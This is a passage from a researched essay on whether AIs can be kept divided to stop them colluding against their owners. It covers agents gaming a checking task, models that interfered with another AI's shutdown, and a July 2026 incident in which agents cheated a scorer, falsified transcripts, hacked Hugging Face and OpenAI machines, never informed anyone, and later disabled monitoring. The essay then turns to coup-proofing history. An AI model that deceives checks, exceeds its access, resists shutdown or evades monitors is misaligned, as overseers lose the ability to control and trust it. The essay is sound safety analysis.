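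Opus 4.8 had also colluded less than earlier Claude models, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) attributes this more to an apparent fear of penalties than to ethics. The reason matters because a model that refrains when it expects to be caught may collude again when detection seems unlikely. The September results show that developers can release a model that is less inclined to collude within about two months of one that does it regularly. They don't show that the newer model would still refuse if the stakes were much higher.

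TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* cautions that a simulation does not prove Opus 5 would run a real business the same way. A person who bluffs at poker may be honest at work. Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has shown that models distinguish tests from reality as reliably as people distinguish games from life.

### Whose side a price-fixing AI is on

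A pricing game has nearly the same structure as the theoretical plots by superintelligences against people. In each, two parties that would otherwise compete can both gain at the expense of a third. The third party is the owner in the plots, but in the pricing experiments it is the customer, and the owner gets the money.

A cartel is therefore poor evidence that a model is disloyal to its owner. Opus 4.6 organised a cartel and Sol betrayed one for the same reason, to increase the balance each had been told to increase, so they were equally faithful to their owners. A model that fixes prices may still misjudge what its owner wants, since price-fixing is a crime in many countries and a real company could face large fines. That would be a failure of alignment, but it would not mean the model had sided with the other AIs.

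These abilities would still be useful in a plot. The models proposed terms, detected when a partner broke them, and retaliated, all with unidentified partners from other companies. They can also find ways to communicate without anyone arranging it, as OpenAI's agents did with an unauthorised message board in July 2026.

The Q-learning programs' high prices depended on the discipline of repeated play, which may not carry over to a plot to seize a data centre. Such a plot might happen only once, and an AI that informed on it might never face its former partners again. Small, repeated offences, such as two agents overlooking each other's poor work every day, are much closer to the pricing experiments.

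### Agents that approve each other's work

Cahyono gave pairs of agents a joint task in which they had to verify each other's work. The verification rule was impossible to satisfy, and the reward favoured accepting the work. Many pairs began to approve work that neither agent had verified. Cahyono saved the history of each such pair and then resumed it under changed conditions, using GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

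When Cahyono told the agents that the reward had stopped, pairs of all three models went on accepting unverified work. A penalty for doing so had no significant effect. These results fit poorly with the theory on both sides, which assumes that an AI weighs its payoffs afresh each time. An owner who raised the reward for honesty might therefore have little effect on agents with a habit of colluding.

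Wiping all of the agents' memory ended the collusion in every history, but wiping only part of it often did not. This gives some experimental support to Drexler's preference for AIs that carry nothing from one task to the next, but a few surviving notes may be enough to sustain collusion.

Replacing only one of the colluders was less effective. Without the reward, the remaining agent still accepted some unverified work, although the newcomer never did. With the reward, the pair colluded again, even when the newcomer was a different model. A company that replaced only one of two dishonest checkers could therefore end up with two again.

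The most reliable remedy was to remove the original cause. Once Cahyono repaired the channel the agents needed to do the job properly, they immediately began rejecting deliberately faulty work as reliably as agents with no history of collusion. This suggests they had colluded to get paid under a rule they couldn't follow, rather than out of any lasting attachment to each other. They still colluded against the person who asked for the checks, but that person had made honest checking impossible and rewarded them for pretending to check.

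### Programs written for a rival to read

The agents in these experiments had to guess what their partners would do. Other researchers have let language models read each other's strategies, which tests whether Tennenholtz's program equilibrium works in practice. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write programs to play the prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program received the opposing program's text and then chose whether to cooperate.

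The models also had to predict other programs' behavior, and they could revise their own programs over a series of games. Some wrote cooperative programs, some wrote programs that sought the highest payoff, and some wrote deceptive ones. Being able to read an opponent's program therefore did not lead every model to cooperate. This is consistent with Tennenholtz's general theorem, under which cooperation is one of many possible equilibria.

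Reading an opponent's code used to be much less useful. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs that could read each other's code. Analysing that code proved so unreliable that the most successful programs didn't use it. The organisers of a later tournament gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead. Language models are far better at understanding unfamiliar code than anything the 2013 entrants could write, so the ability to understand an opponent's code, which the theory requires, is becoming more realistic.

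The 2026 work applies the idea to the dictator game, in which one player decides how to share something and the other must accept the decision. Each player writes a strategy that can depend on the other's strategy, and a neutral mechanism carries out the conditions they write. Two strategies with similar conditions for cooperating can recognise each other and cooperate, even if the players never interact.

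In both cases, however, the researchers made the players' promises credible by running the programs themselves, so a player could not submit one program and run another. AIs plotting against their owner would need a machine that they all trusted to run their programs, and anyone with administrator access to that machine could change what it ran. The programs were also short texts written to be read, unlike a model's weights. An AI with a cooperative program may also have different plans for anything the program does not cover.

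### Models that spare other models

The models discussed so far had something to gain from cooperating, even if only a higher score. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether a model would protect another AI without such a reward. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one of their scenarios, in which Gemini 3 Pro worked for a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company instructed it to decommission a server, which would have meant the end of another AI.

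*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model evaluated sometimes went against its instructions in order to protect another model, although nobody had given it that goal. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. They come from six companies, so the behaviour is not specific to one developer's training.

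The most striking rate was for Gemini 3 Flash, which interfered with another agent's shutdown 99.7% of the time, according to AI Productivity's *Berkeley Study*. That rate should not be generalized to all the models or scenarios. Even if every model showed a behavior at least occasionally, some may have shown it rarely.

Even so, this result bears on loyalty in a way the cartels do not, because the model put another AI's survival ahead of a person's direct order. An owner who relies on AIs to restrain each other needs them to put the owner's orders first. The owner could not fix this problem by offering the model more than the other AI did, because the other AI had offered nothing.

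The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models may have learned from human writing to protect others, including strangers. They may also have a general aversion to harming other agents, or there may be "something resembling AI solidarity". A model with a general aversion to harm should be reluctant to hurt humans too, and so less likely to join a violent plot, whereas solidarity among AIs would make it more likely to join. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could make the model choose between sparing another AI and protecting a person.

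Role-play may also explain part of the result. OpenBrain is the name of the leading AI company in *AI 2027*, a widely read fictional scenario from 2025 in which AIs turn against their developers. A model trained on text about that story might continue the experiment's scenario in the same spirit. Stories about machines that refuse to let each other die are also much older than language models. An unusual scenario with a single dramatic choice could easily lead a model to treat it as fiction.

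A model may also refuse to delete another AI out of caution rather than sympathy. A careful technician might hesitate to destroy the only copy of an expensive database, and might even save it in defiance of orders. If models also refuse to delete irreplaceable files that contain no AI, caution explains the result better than loyalty to other machines does.

None of these explanations involves the kind of bargain Yudkowsky expects. The surviving model had made no promise, and the model that spared it did not need to read its code or predict its choices. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that superintelligences would agree to divide the world between them. But it is fairly direct evidence that a present-day model may fail to act against another when told to, and the motive makes little difference to the person who gave the order.

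An owner can often avoid the problem by having an engineer or an ordinary script carry out a shutdown. Judging whether an AI has misbehaved is much harder to do without another model. A model monitoring for misconduct may well understand that an honest report would get the other model shut down, and it could keep quiet because it is reluctant to cause that.

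## OpenAI's agents in July 2026, an observed case

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to isolate each agent from the others and from the internet. The agents found each other anyway and worked together for days, and none of them told anyone at OpenAI. Later that month, agents took control of some of OpenAI's own research computers.

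This case was not a planned experiment, but it left unusually full records, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August, which also covers the weeks before and after that July period. The outside investigators did not check OpenAI's report.

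### How the agents found each other

In May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in a storage service that many agents shared, asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By late June, agents had gained administrator access to the service.

A security alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to a hacking test called ExploitGym, where they saw that its agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents then used the service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July, and responders discovered that agents had taken it over. The responders rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand how significant the message board was.

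The agents' habit of using a message board persisted after the messages were erased. The research model behind most of the later activity had trained while the earlier board existed, and its copies set up a new board within a day of the tests resuming.

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The test's creators estimate that the specified flaw cannot be used to get the flag in 30–40% of the programs, so an honest agent cannot succeed on those tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with impossible tasks searched widely for a way to cheat, and the shared service was one of the few things they could reach.

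OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with a large enough budget to run for days. About 95% of those in the attack on Hugging Face were copies of the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release. It had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

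Late on 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They often understood messages that a person would have found meaningless without more context, perhaps because the writer and the reader were usually copies of the same model.

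Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task and could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper, which led them to believe that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. So they spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI did not run.

### The division of labour

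About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent decided to delegate, and while it was active it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with the new agent.

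The newcomer divided the cheating into three projects. Some agents tried to swap the programs they had to break into for easier ones, others tried to deceive the scorer, and others tried to falsify the record of their own actions. Each project had an agent in charge, which could delegate parts of it. An agent could veto a plan or ask the others to wait while it used a shared resource.

These customs sometimes worked well. One team had made a modified program that only one member was supposed to update. The program disappeared, and that member did not answer. A teammate with a spare copy was unsure whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the program missing. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the program when nobody objected. The member who had not answered later returned and thanked the teammate.

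At other times the customs broke down. One agent announced a risky plan and said it would proceed unless somebody objected within about 40 seconds. Another suspected a reckless or malicious colleague after somebody overwrote its work despite its request to hold off. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. At least 19 agents then adopted digital signatures to prove who they were, but one of them apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

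The agents never found a general way past the check they expected, but they learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts contain such falsifications. Every falsification the investigators found was a small, obvious test.

The agents cooperated without most of what theorists thought AIs would need. They proved nothing about each other's code, built no joint successor, and rarely bargained. They cooperated for more than four days before they began to verify who had written a message. But their interests hardly conflicted. OpenAI scored each agent separately, and one agent's success did not hurt the others, so the game was far from constant-sum. The case shows how AIs behaved when their owner had tried to keep them apart but had given them no reason to compete.

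### Agents that risked their own tasks

Several projects required agents to run experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. For example, an agent might disable the program it had to break into, to see whether the modified version would replace it. If the experiment failed, the agent could not restore the original. Another kind of experiment sent information about the scorer to the board only after the agent running it had finished, too late for that agent to benefit.

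The coordinating agent appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents whose budgets were nearly exhausted. On 9 July, a volunteer agreed to try something that might crash it permanently and promised to report the result, but it never posted again. Within ten minutes, the others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

Some of these sacrifices were smaller than they look. Agents that had seen the reverse-engineered flag believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did. The others called them poisoned, and recruiters reminded them that they had little left to lose. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to give it up for an experiment, then decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

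Others held back. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay for two hours, until another told it that the results could save hundreds of agents and pressed it to keep its word. It seems to have agreed. The agent that first proposed sending back information about the scorer cancelled a more ambitious version just before its turn. It estimated that the experiment would be useful in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry more than a 20% risk of spoiling its submission.

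So the agents did not value the group above everything else. But Wijk and colleagues saw no agents that used the others' discoveries without contributing to the shared work. Many agents wrote that they were helping their "peers" or the "collective" even when they expected no benefit. Anyone who hopes to divide AIs by offering individual rewards would have to offer enough to outweigh this inclination as well as any explicit deal among the AIs.

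### The attack on Hugging Face

On 9 July, the agent that founded the board noticed that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked whether anyone had login credentials. The next day, another agent found working credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them. Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private files.

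Hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects and joined the attack. About 700 took part, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board. They divided the work again, with a few agents assigning the rest to parts of the intrusion. According to OpenAI, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines in under 13 hours.

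At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that had done most to coordinate the attack. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, which KQED reports was days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face says the intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

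The agents did not fight to keep what they had taken. Some noticed that their credentials had stopped working, and one guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. The coordinating agent had apparently already lost interest, because its team had found nothing on Hugging Face's network that would help with the test.

The investigators had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

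| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents that sought computers or credentials pose a problem for Drexler's argument that an AI with a limited task has no reason to seek power. These agents had a narrow task, a fixed budget and an end point, and they still gathered as much access as they could. The impossible tasks probably explain much of this, since an agent that can pass honestly has less reason to seek extra access. But developers cannot always tell in advance which tasks are impossible.

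Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another asked the board for consent to request access to a dataset by emailing its owner from an account it had reached through a hacked machine. A third agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had asked complied. But these concerns rarely changed much. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

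### Why nobody informed

Wijk and colleagues searched every transcript for agents that tried to alert a human to the cheating or hacking, or thought about doing so. They found between three and six that considered alerting a human, and none that did. One reasoned that reporting was not its task. Others saw no easy way to report and did not look for one. An agent that came across a leaked private key called for urgent action, but it sent the warning to the message board, where the agents responsible were likely to read it.

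The investigators do not say whether the agents had a proper channel for reporting. At least one could have sent an email, but only from an account it had no right to use. An agent could also have written a warning in its transcript, but OpenAI did not yet have a system that would have read it in time. Nobody had asked the agents to watch each other or offered them a reward for informing, both of which the owner does in the worked example of two plotting AIs. An agent that reported the cheating might well have ended its own run.

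The silence of so many agents is still some evidence of how often they inform without being asked. Suppose that each of the 1,200 agents decided independently whether to report, with the same probability *p*. The chance that none of them reported would be (1 − *p*)¹²⁰⁰, which is about six in a million if *p* is 1% and 5% if *p* is about 0.25%. On these assumptions, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about one agent in 400 would have reported.

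The agents were not independent, however. Nearly all were copies of one model, working on similar tasks. They also read each other's messages, so an unsure agent could see hundreds of others taking part. Twelve hundred copies that always made the same choice would provide only one observation. The table shows how the limit changes with the number of independent decisions.

| Independent decisions | Highest reporting rate that fits the silence, at 95% confidence |
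|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 2 | 78% |

The bottom row would apply if each of the two models had in effect made a single choice. That understates how much can be learned, because copies of the same model behaved differently. A few considered reporting, one refused to join the attack, and some backed out of risky experiments. But nobody knows how many independent decisions the 1,200 agents represent, so 0.25% is far more precise than the evidence allows.

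Uncertainty about the rate should give little reassurance to an owner who hoped that having many AIs would offer protection. Most of the conditions that Drexler lists as helping AIs collude were present, and none of the thousand potential informants reported anything. Using two models didn't help either, although both came from the same company and may have learned similar habits there.

However, if copies decide alike, their developer may be able to change them all at once. After the incident, OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software it gives customers. In preliminary experiments, the model broke into infrastructure less than a hundredth as often. OpenAI has not published a similar test of whether instructions would make agents report each other. Such a test would take few resources and be more informative than the absence of reports in July.

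The transcripts were so long that the investigators also relied heavily on an AI to search them for informants. They spent about $400,000 in computing credits on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's account did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked another copy to review the case, it suggested that the first copy had overstated the problem.

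Wijk and colleagues found no instance of Sol lying to them, but they doubt they would have noticed one. They were in much the same position as an owner who uses one AI to report on another. It seems unlikely that an agent alerted OpenAI and everyone overlooked the alert, since the company was also investigating. The counts of motives and doubts are less reliable.

### Control of OpenAI's own computers

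The agents also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July, agents in a later run, based on a different internal model, found keys that earlier agents had stolen and left in the shared storage service, and used them to regain administrator access to the service. As in Cahyono's experiments, where a few surviving notes could sustain collusion, the later agents continued the work of agents they had never interacted with.

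That afternoon, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of research machines, created an administrator account, and read 956 stored passwords and keys. Some of these belonged to the tool OpenAI uses to monitor its own security, which had already raised an alert at 12:03. One of the agents solved its assigned task at 17:34, and OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

OpenAI's report describes the cluster as part of a cloud service, so a cloud company probably owned the machines and OpenAI used them under a contract. The agents took only software permissions and credentials, and did not touch the title, the contract, the building or the power supply. The permissions and credentials were enough for them to run what they wanted on somebody else's hardware for several hours.

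OpenAI recovered quickly once it acted. By the next day, responders had removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They then rebuilt the whole cluster. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. It had missed another version from the same family, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

How long detection took depends on when one starts counting.

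| Starting point | Time until OpenAI began stopping the tests |
|---|---|
| The alert that first led staff to the message board, 27 June | 22 days |
| The first request for help on the main July board, 8 July | Nearly 11 days |
| The first disclosure of Hugging Face's private files, 11 July | About 8½ days |
| The alert of 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |

These events support, in one respect, the claim that owners have final control, because the agents stopped when OpenAI decided to stop them. Administrator access did not let them continue once the company ended their runs, and OpenAI's report mentions no attempt to copy a model's weights to another company's machines. Hugging Face also regained control of servers on which intruders had held administrator rights. The sudden end of so many runs on 12 July is further evidence that a shutdown works, even if nobody intended that one.

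But the off switch was available from the beginning, and it could protect people only if someone used it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had an alert and an accurate explanation of its cause, but saw no reason to end the test. They had to weigh a certain interruption to their research against a danger that probably looked small. Even on 19 July, almost four hours passed between the alert and the agents gaining control of the first underlying machine.

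OpenAI has since reduced its reliance on that kind of judgment. It now monitors the reasoning of more agents, and wants staff to be notified within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the July agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face.

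The agents also didn't seriously test the off switch. They were trying to pass an exam, and they rarely wrote about hiding from people. An AI that expected a shutdown and was trying to prevent it could have used those hours, and the monitoring tool's credentials, to resist. The recovery shows that an owner can retake its machines from software that isn't trying to keep them. It is still unknown whether an owner could retake them from a more capable system determined to keep them.

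### California sues the owner

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state argues that OpenAI's poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with the rights of a whole community.

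According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by withholding details of the incidents it knew about (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

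Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court found each responsible for a thousand violations, the total would be $5 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The other demands could matter much more. The state wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices in question and a judge to order the company to change them. A coalition of 15 states is also demanding an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

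The lawsuit shows that an owner can be responsible for something it does not control. California wants to hold OpenAI liable for its agents' actions, just as a farmer may have to pay for crops trampled by an escaped bull. The agents own nothing and cannot be defendants. Holding the owner liable does not restrain an agent during an attack, but it gives the owner a reason to spend money on better containment beforehand, as long as the owner is still able to build it.

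### Disagreement over how alarming it was

Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, found the incident much worse than she had expected. Six months earlier, a typical case of cheating was a single agent editing a test so it would pass. In July, more than a thousand agents ran research projects that outlasted the agents that started them. She wrote that, compared with the earlier cases, this felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover through the AI company itself.

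She expects that by early 2027, agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, though she does not predict a takeover within months. The operation might then recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed it more and more work. In her view, the July agents could easily have hidden from people if they had happened to worry about people instead of an automated scorer. She fears that later agents will hide better, and that the July incident may have been the last clear warning.

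OpenAI interprets the incident more mildly, calling it an "outlier scenario" in its report and saying it required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Some readers of Cotra's essay also found the idea of rogue agents misleading. They thought the systems were trying very hard to finish a task, and that talking to each other and deceiving the scorer happened to be useful. Others asked why OpenAI had let the test machines connect to anything at all.

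The sceptics describe the motives more accurately. Nearly everything the agents wrote concerned the test, and they lost interest in Hugging Face once it no longer seemed useful. They had no evident plan beyond their runs, apart from passing on their notes. Cotra's estimate of 50% is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how to measure the distance to a takeover, and the missing steps may be the hardest.

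But OpenAI's own training produced much of the combination, which makes its explanation less reassuring. The company found that it had sometimes rewarded models for cheating during training. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward. In one of the training runs behind the research model, this kind of infrastructure probing became more common over time, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents.

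Persistence and collaboration are also qualities that customers want. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including ones anyone can download, to be just as capable soon. Impossible tasks are also common outside tests, because people often ask for things their software or permissions do not allow.

A later discovery makes the milder interpretation harder to accept. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress security alerts and disable monitoring. The July agents had concentrated on deceiving an automated scorer. Interfering with the monitors people rely on is closer to the behaviour Cotra fears, whatever the agents' reasons.

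## Historical cases of rulers weaker than those they relied on

Rulers have always depended on soldiers who could overthrow them, so history offers some evidence on whether a weaker party can stay in charge by keeping stronger ones divided. Skeptics writing about AI often cite European colonialism. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote in an online comment that the European powers fought each other constantly, yet divided much of the world between them more or less peacefully. A native people that expected the European balance of power to protect it would have been badly mistaken. He thinks AIs might likewise compete fiercely, or even fight, and still exclude people from any deal they reach.

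In 1900, eight powers sent troops to China together to put down the Boxer uprising. Two of them, Russia and Japan, were at war with each other by 1904. But the eight did not annex China, partly because each feared that the others would gain more from dividing it.

### Cortés and his allies

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes how small European forces conquered large empires while quarrelling among themselves. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and no permission to conquer it. The Spanish governor sent a force twice that size to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and absorbed it into his own. In the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control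 of the whole region.

Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, asks why no local ruler exploited the split among the Spaniards in the same way. He suggests that the Spaniards had more experience of conquest and were presumably united "in the ways that mattered". The second suggestion explains little, since nobody could have known beforehand which ways would matter.

Divide and conquer succeeded in the conquest of Mexico, where the hugely outnumbered Spaniards won by turning their opponents against each other. Their native allies tried something similar, hoping to use the Spaniards against the Aztecs, but misjudged what the Spaniards would do afterwards. People who set superintelligent AIs against each other would be in the allies' position if the AIs could judge people better than people could judge the AIs.

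### Rulers who divide their own forces

The Aztecs' enemies did not recruit, train or pay the Spaniards, whereas a company trains and runs its AIs. Rulers who set up rivals to their own armies are a closer comparison. In this strategy, which political scientists call counterbalancing, the ruler creates a force outside the army's chain of command, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia, and hopes that it will stop a coup.

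*Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) compiled data on 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. Using such data, *Preventing Coups d’état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the military with other security forces. However, those rulers did not face fewer attempts, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force.

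How much a ruler gains from a new force depends on how far it lowers the success rate of coups and how much it raises the chance of an attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler faces a 10% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed. The chance of losing power within ten years is about 40%. If a new force cuts the success rate to 30% but raises the chance of an attempt to 15% in its first year, the ten-year risk falls to about 27%. If it cuts the success rate only to 45%, with the same first-year rise in attempts, the risk is still about 38%.

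De Bruin also closely studied sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, to find out why counterbalancing works. One possible reason is that commanders of separate forces seldom meet, which makes it hard to plan a coup together. The other is that plotters cannot convincingly promise a rival force that it will keep its position under the new regime. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, she found that the second reason mattered much more, as rival forces resisted largely because they expected to lose their status if the coup succeeded.

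This is evidence about Drexler's proposals for keeping AIs from colluding, many of which make it harder for AIs to communicate or act together. Among soldiers, at least, such obstacles seem to matter less than whether each force has something to lose. An owner who relied on several AIs would therefore want each to expect to be worse off if another took over.

New militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Intelligence services are the nearest human equivalent to AI informants, so this finding weakens the case that informants would deter plots.

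But the new forces may not have caused the coup attempts. A ruler who already fears a coup has more reason to create a new force, and De Bruin could not rule out this explanation. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) makes it more plausible by arguing that dictators are more likely to divide their forces after a failed coup, since a country that has just had one attempt may well have another, whatever its ruler does.

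Other researchers are more skeptical of such measures. In *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, Albrecht found that coups in the Middle East and North Africa became rarer between 1950 and 2013, but a ruler's risk of being overthrown by one stayed constant, even in autocracies that took precautions. Gutmann, who reviewed De Bruin's book, wrote that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

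A rival force can do a lot of damage even if it defeats a coup. De Bruin (2021) warns in *6+1 Questions* that having several armed forces makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. A force strong enough to stop a coup may also be strong enough to stage one. Members of an elite special-forces unit tried to overthrow Benin's elected government in December 2025. Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes (2026) argue in *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* that American counterterrorism strategy in West Africa is raising the risk of coups.

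Most armies could overthrow their governments but do not try. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin counted more than 50 coup attempts worldwide in the two decades before 2020. With about 190 countries, that is roughly a 1.3% chance of an attempt per country each year. She attributes the American army's restraint partly to professional ethics and a norm against interfering in politics. Such restraint is closer to successfully aligning AI systems than to successfully playing them against each other. A constant risk of 1.3% a year would also add up to about 48% over fifty years, which is a poor prospect for anyone who wants to control AI permanently.

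### Egypt in 1250

People who reject the colonial comparison sometimes point out that AIs, unlike the conquistadors, start out serving particular owners. Kokotajlo replied with a story about an imaginary island, Atlantis, which Europeans can enter only with permission. The islanders hire Europeans as servants and craftsmen but forbid themselves to learn European ideas, a rule that represents people's inability to keep up with AI. By 1800, the Europeans do nearly all the work and outnumber the islanders by 100 to 1. Kokotajlo finds it implausible that the islanders would still be in charge. Because the story is invented, it illustrates his view but isn't evidence for it. Servants did take over in medieval Egypt.

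Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, relied on mamluks, soldiers he had bought as slaves. Masters usually freed their mamluks after training, but expected lifelong loyalty in return. The sultan died in November 1249, during an invasion by the French king Louis IX, and mamluk commanders helped to defeat the French a few months later. Al-Salih's heir, Turanshah, then arrived from a distant post and began to promote his own followers over his father's men. His father's mamluks killed him on 2 May 1250.

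The mamluks made al-Salih's widow the ruler, then replaced her with one of their own commanders, Aybak. For a while, a child from the old dynasty shared the title of sultan with him but had no power. The ruler of Syria, a relative of the dead sultan, tried to retake Egypt by force, but the mamluks defeated him.

The mamluks did not stay united. In 1254 Aybak ordered the killing of a rival commander, Aktay, and some of Aktay's men fled to Syria and served the old dynasty there. The dynasty did not regain Egypt, even though this was the kind of split a weaker party might hope to exploit. Later sultans often failed to pass the throne to their sons because another powerful mamluk took it. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

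Al-Salih's purchase of the soldiers did not protect his son, Turanshah. The case is an imperfect test of legal title, because so many of the mamluks were already free. But Turanshah also had the dynasty's claim to the throne, and no force nearby was both willing and strong enough to defend it. The killing also fits De Bruin's findings, since Turanshah was promoting a rival group and the established soldiers acted while they could still win.

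Some slave soldiers removed rulers without taking the throne themselves. The janissaries, the Ottomans' slave infantry, killed Sultan Osman II in 1622 and deposed several other sultans, but each time another member of the dynasty succeeded. In 1826, Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the janissaries with the help of other troops. The Ottoman family kept its title for centuries, but for much of that time the soldiers could depose or kill a sultan who displeased them.

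### Siam between Britain and France

Siam, now Thailand, did better with two neighbours, each much stronger than itself. In the late nineteenth century, Britain held Burma to the west and was extending its influence in Malaya to the south, while France held Vietnam and Cambodia to the east. In July 1893, French warships forced their way past the fort at the mouth of Bangkok's river. Siam had hoped for Britain's help, but Britain did not fight, and Siam gave up its territory east of the Mekong, in what is now Laos.

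Britain and France then agreed, in 1896, that neither would send troops into the central river valley around Bangkok without the other's consent. They decided Siam's future without including it, much as Kokotajlo would expect. But their agreement preserved Siam's independence, because each preferred a weak state between their colonies to a shared border.

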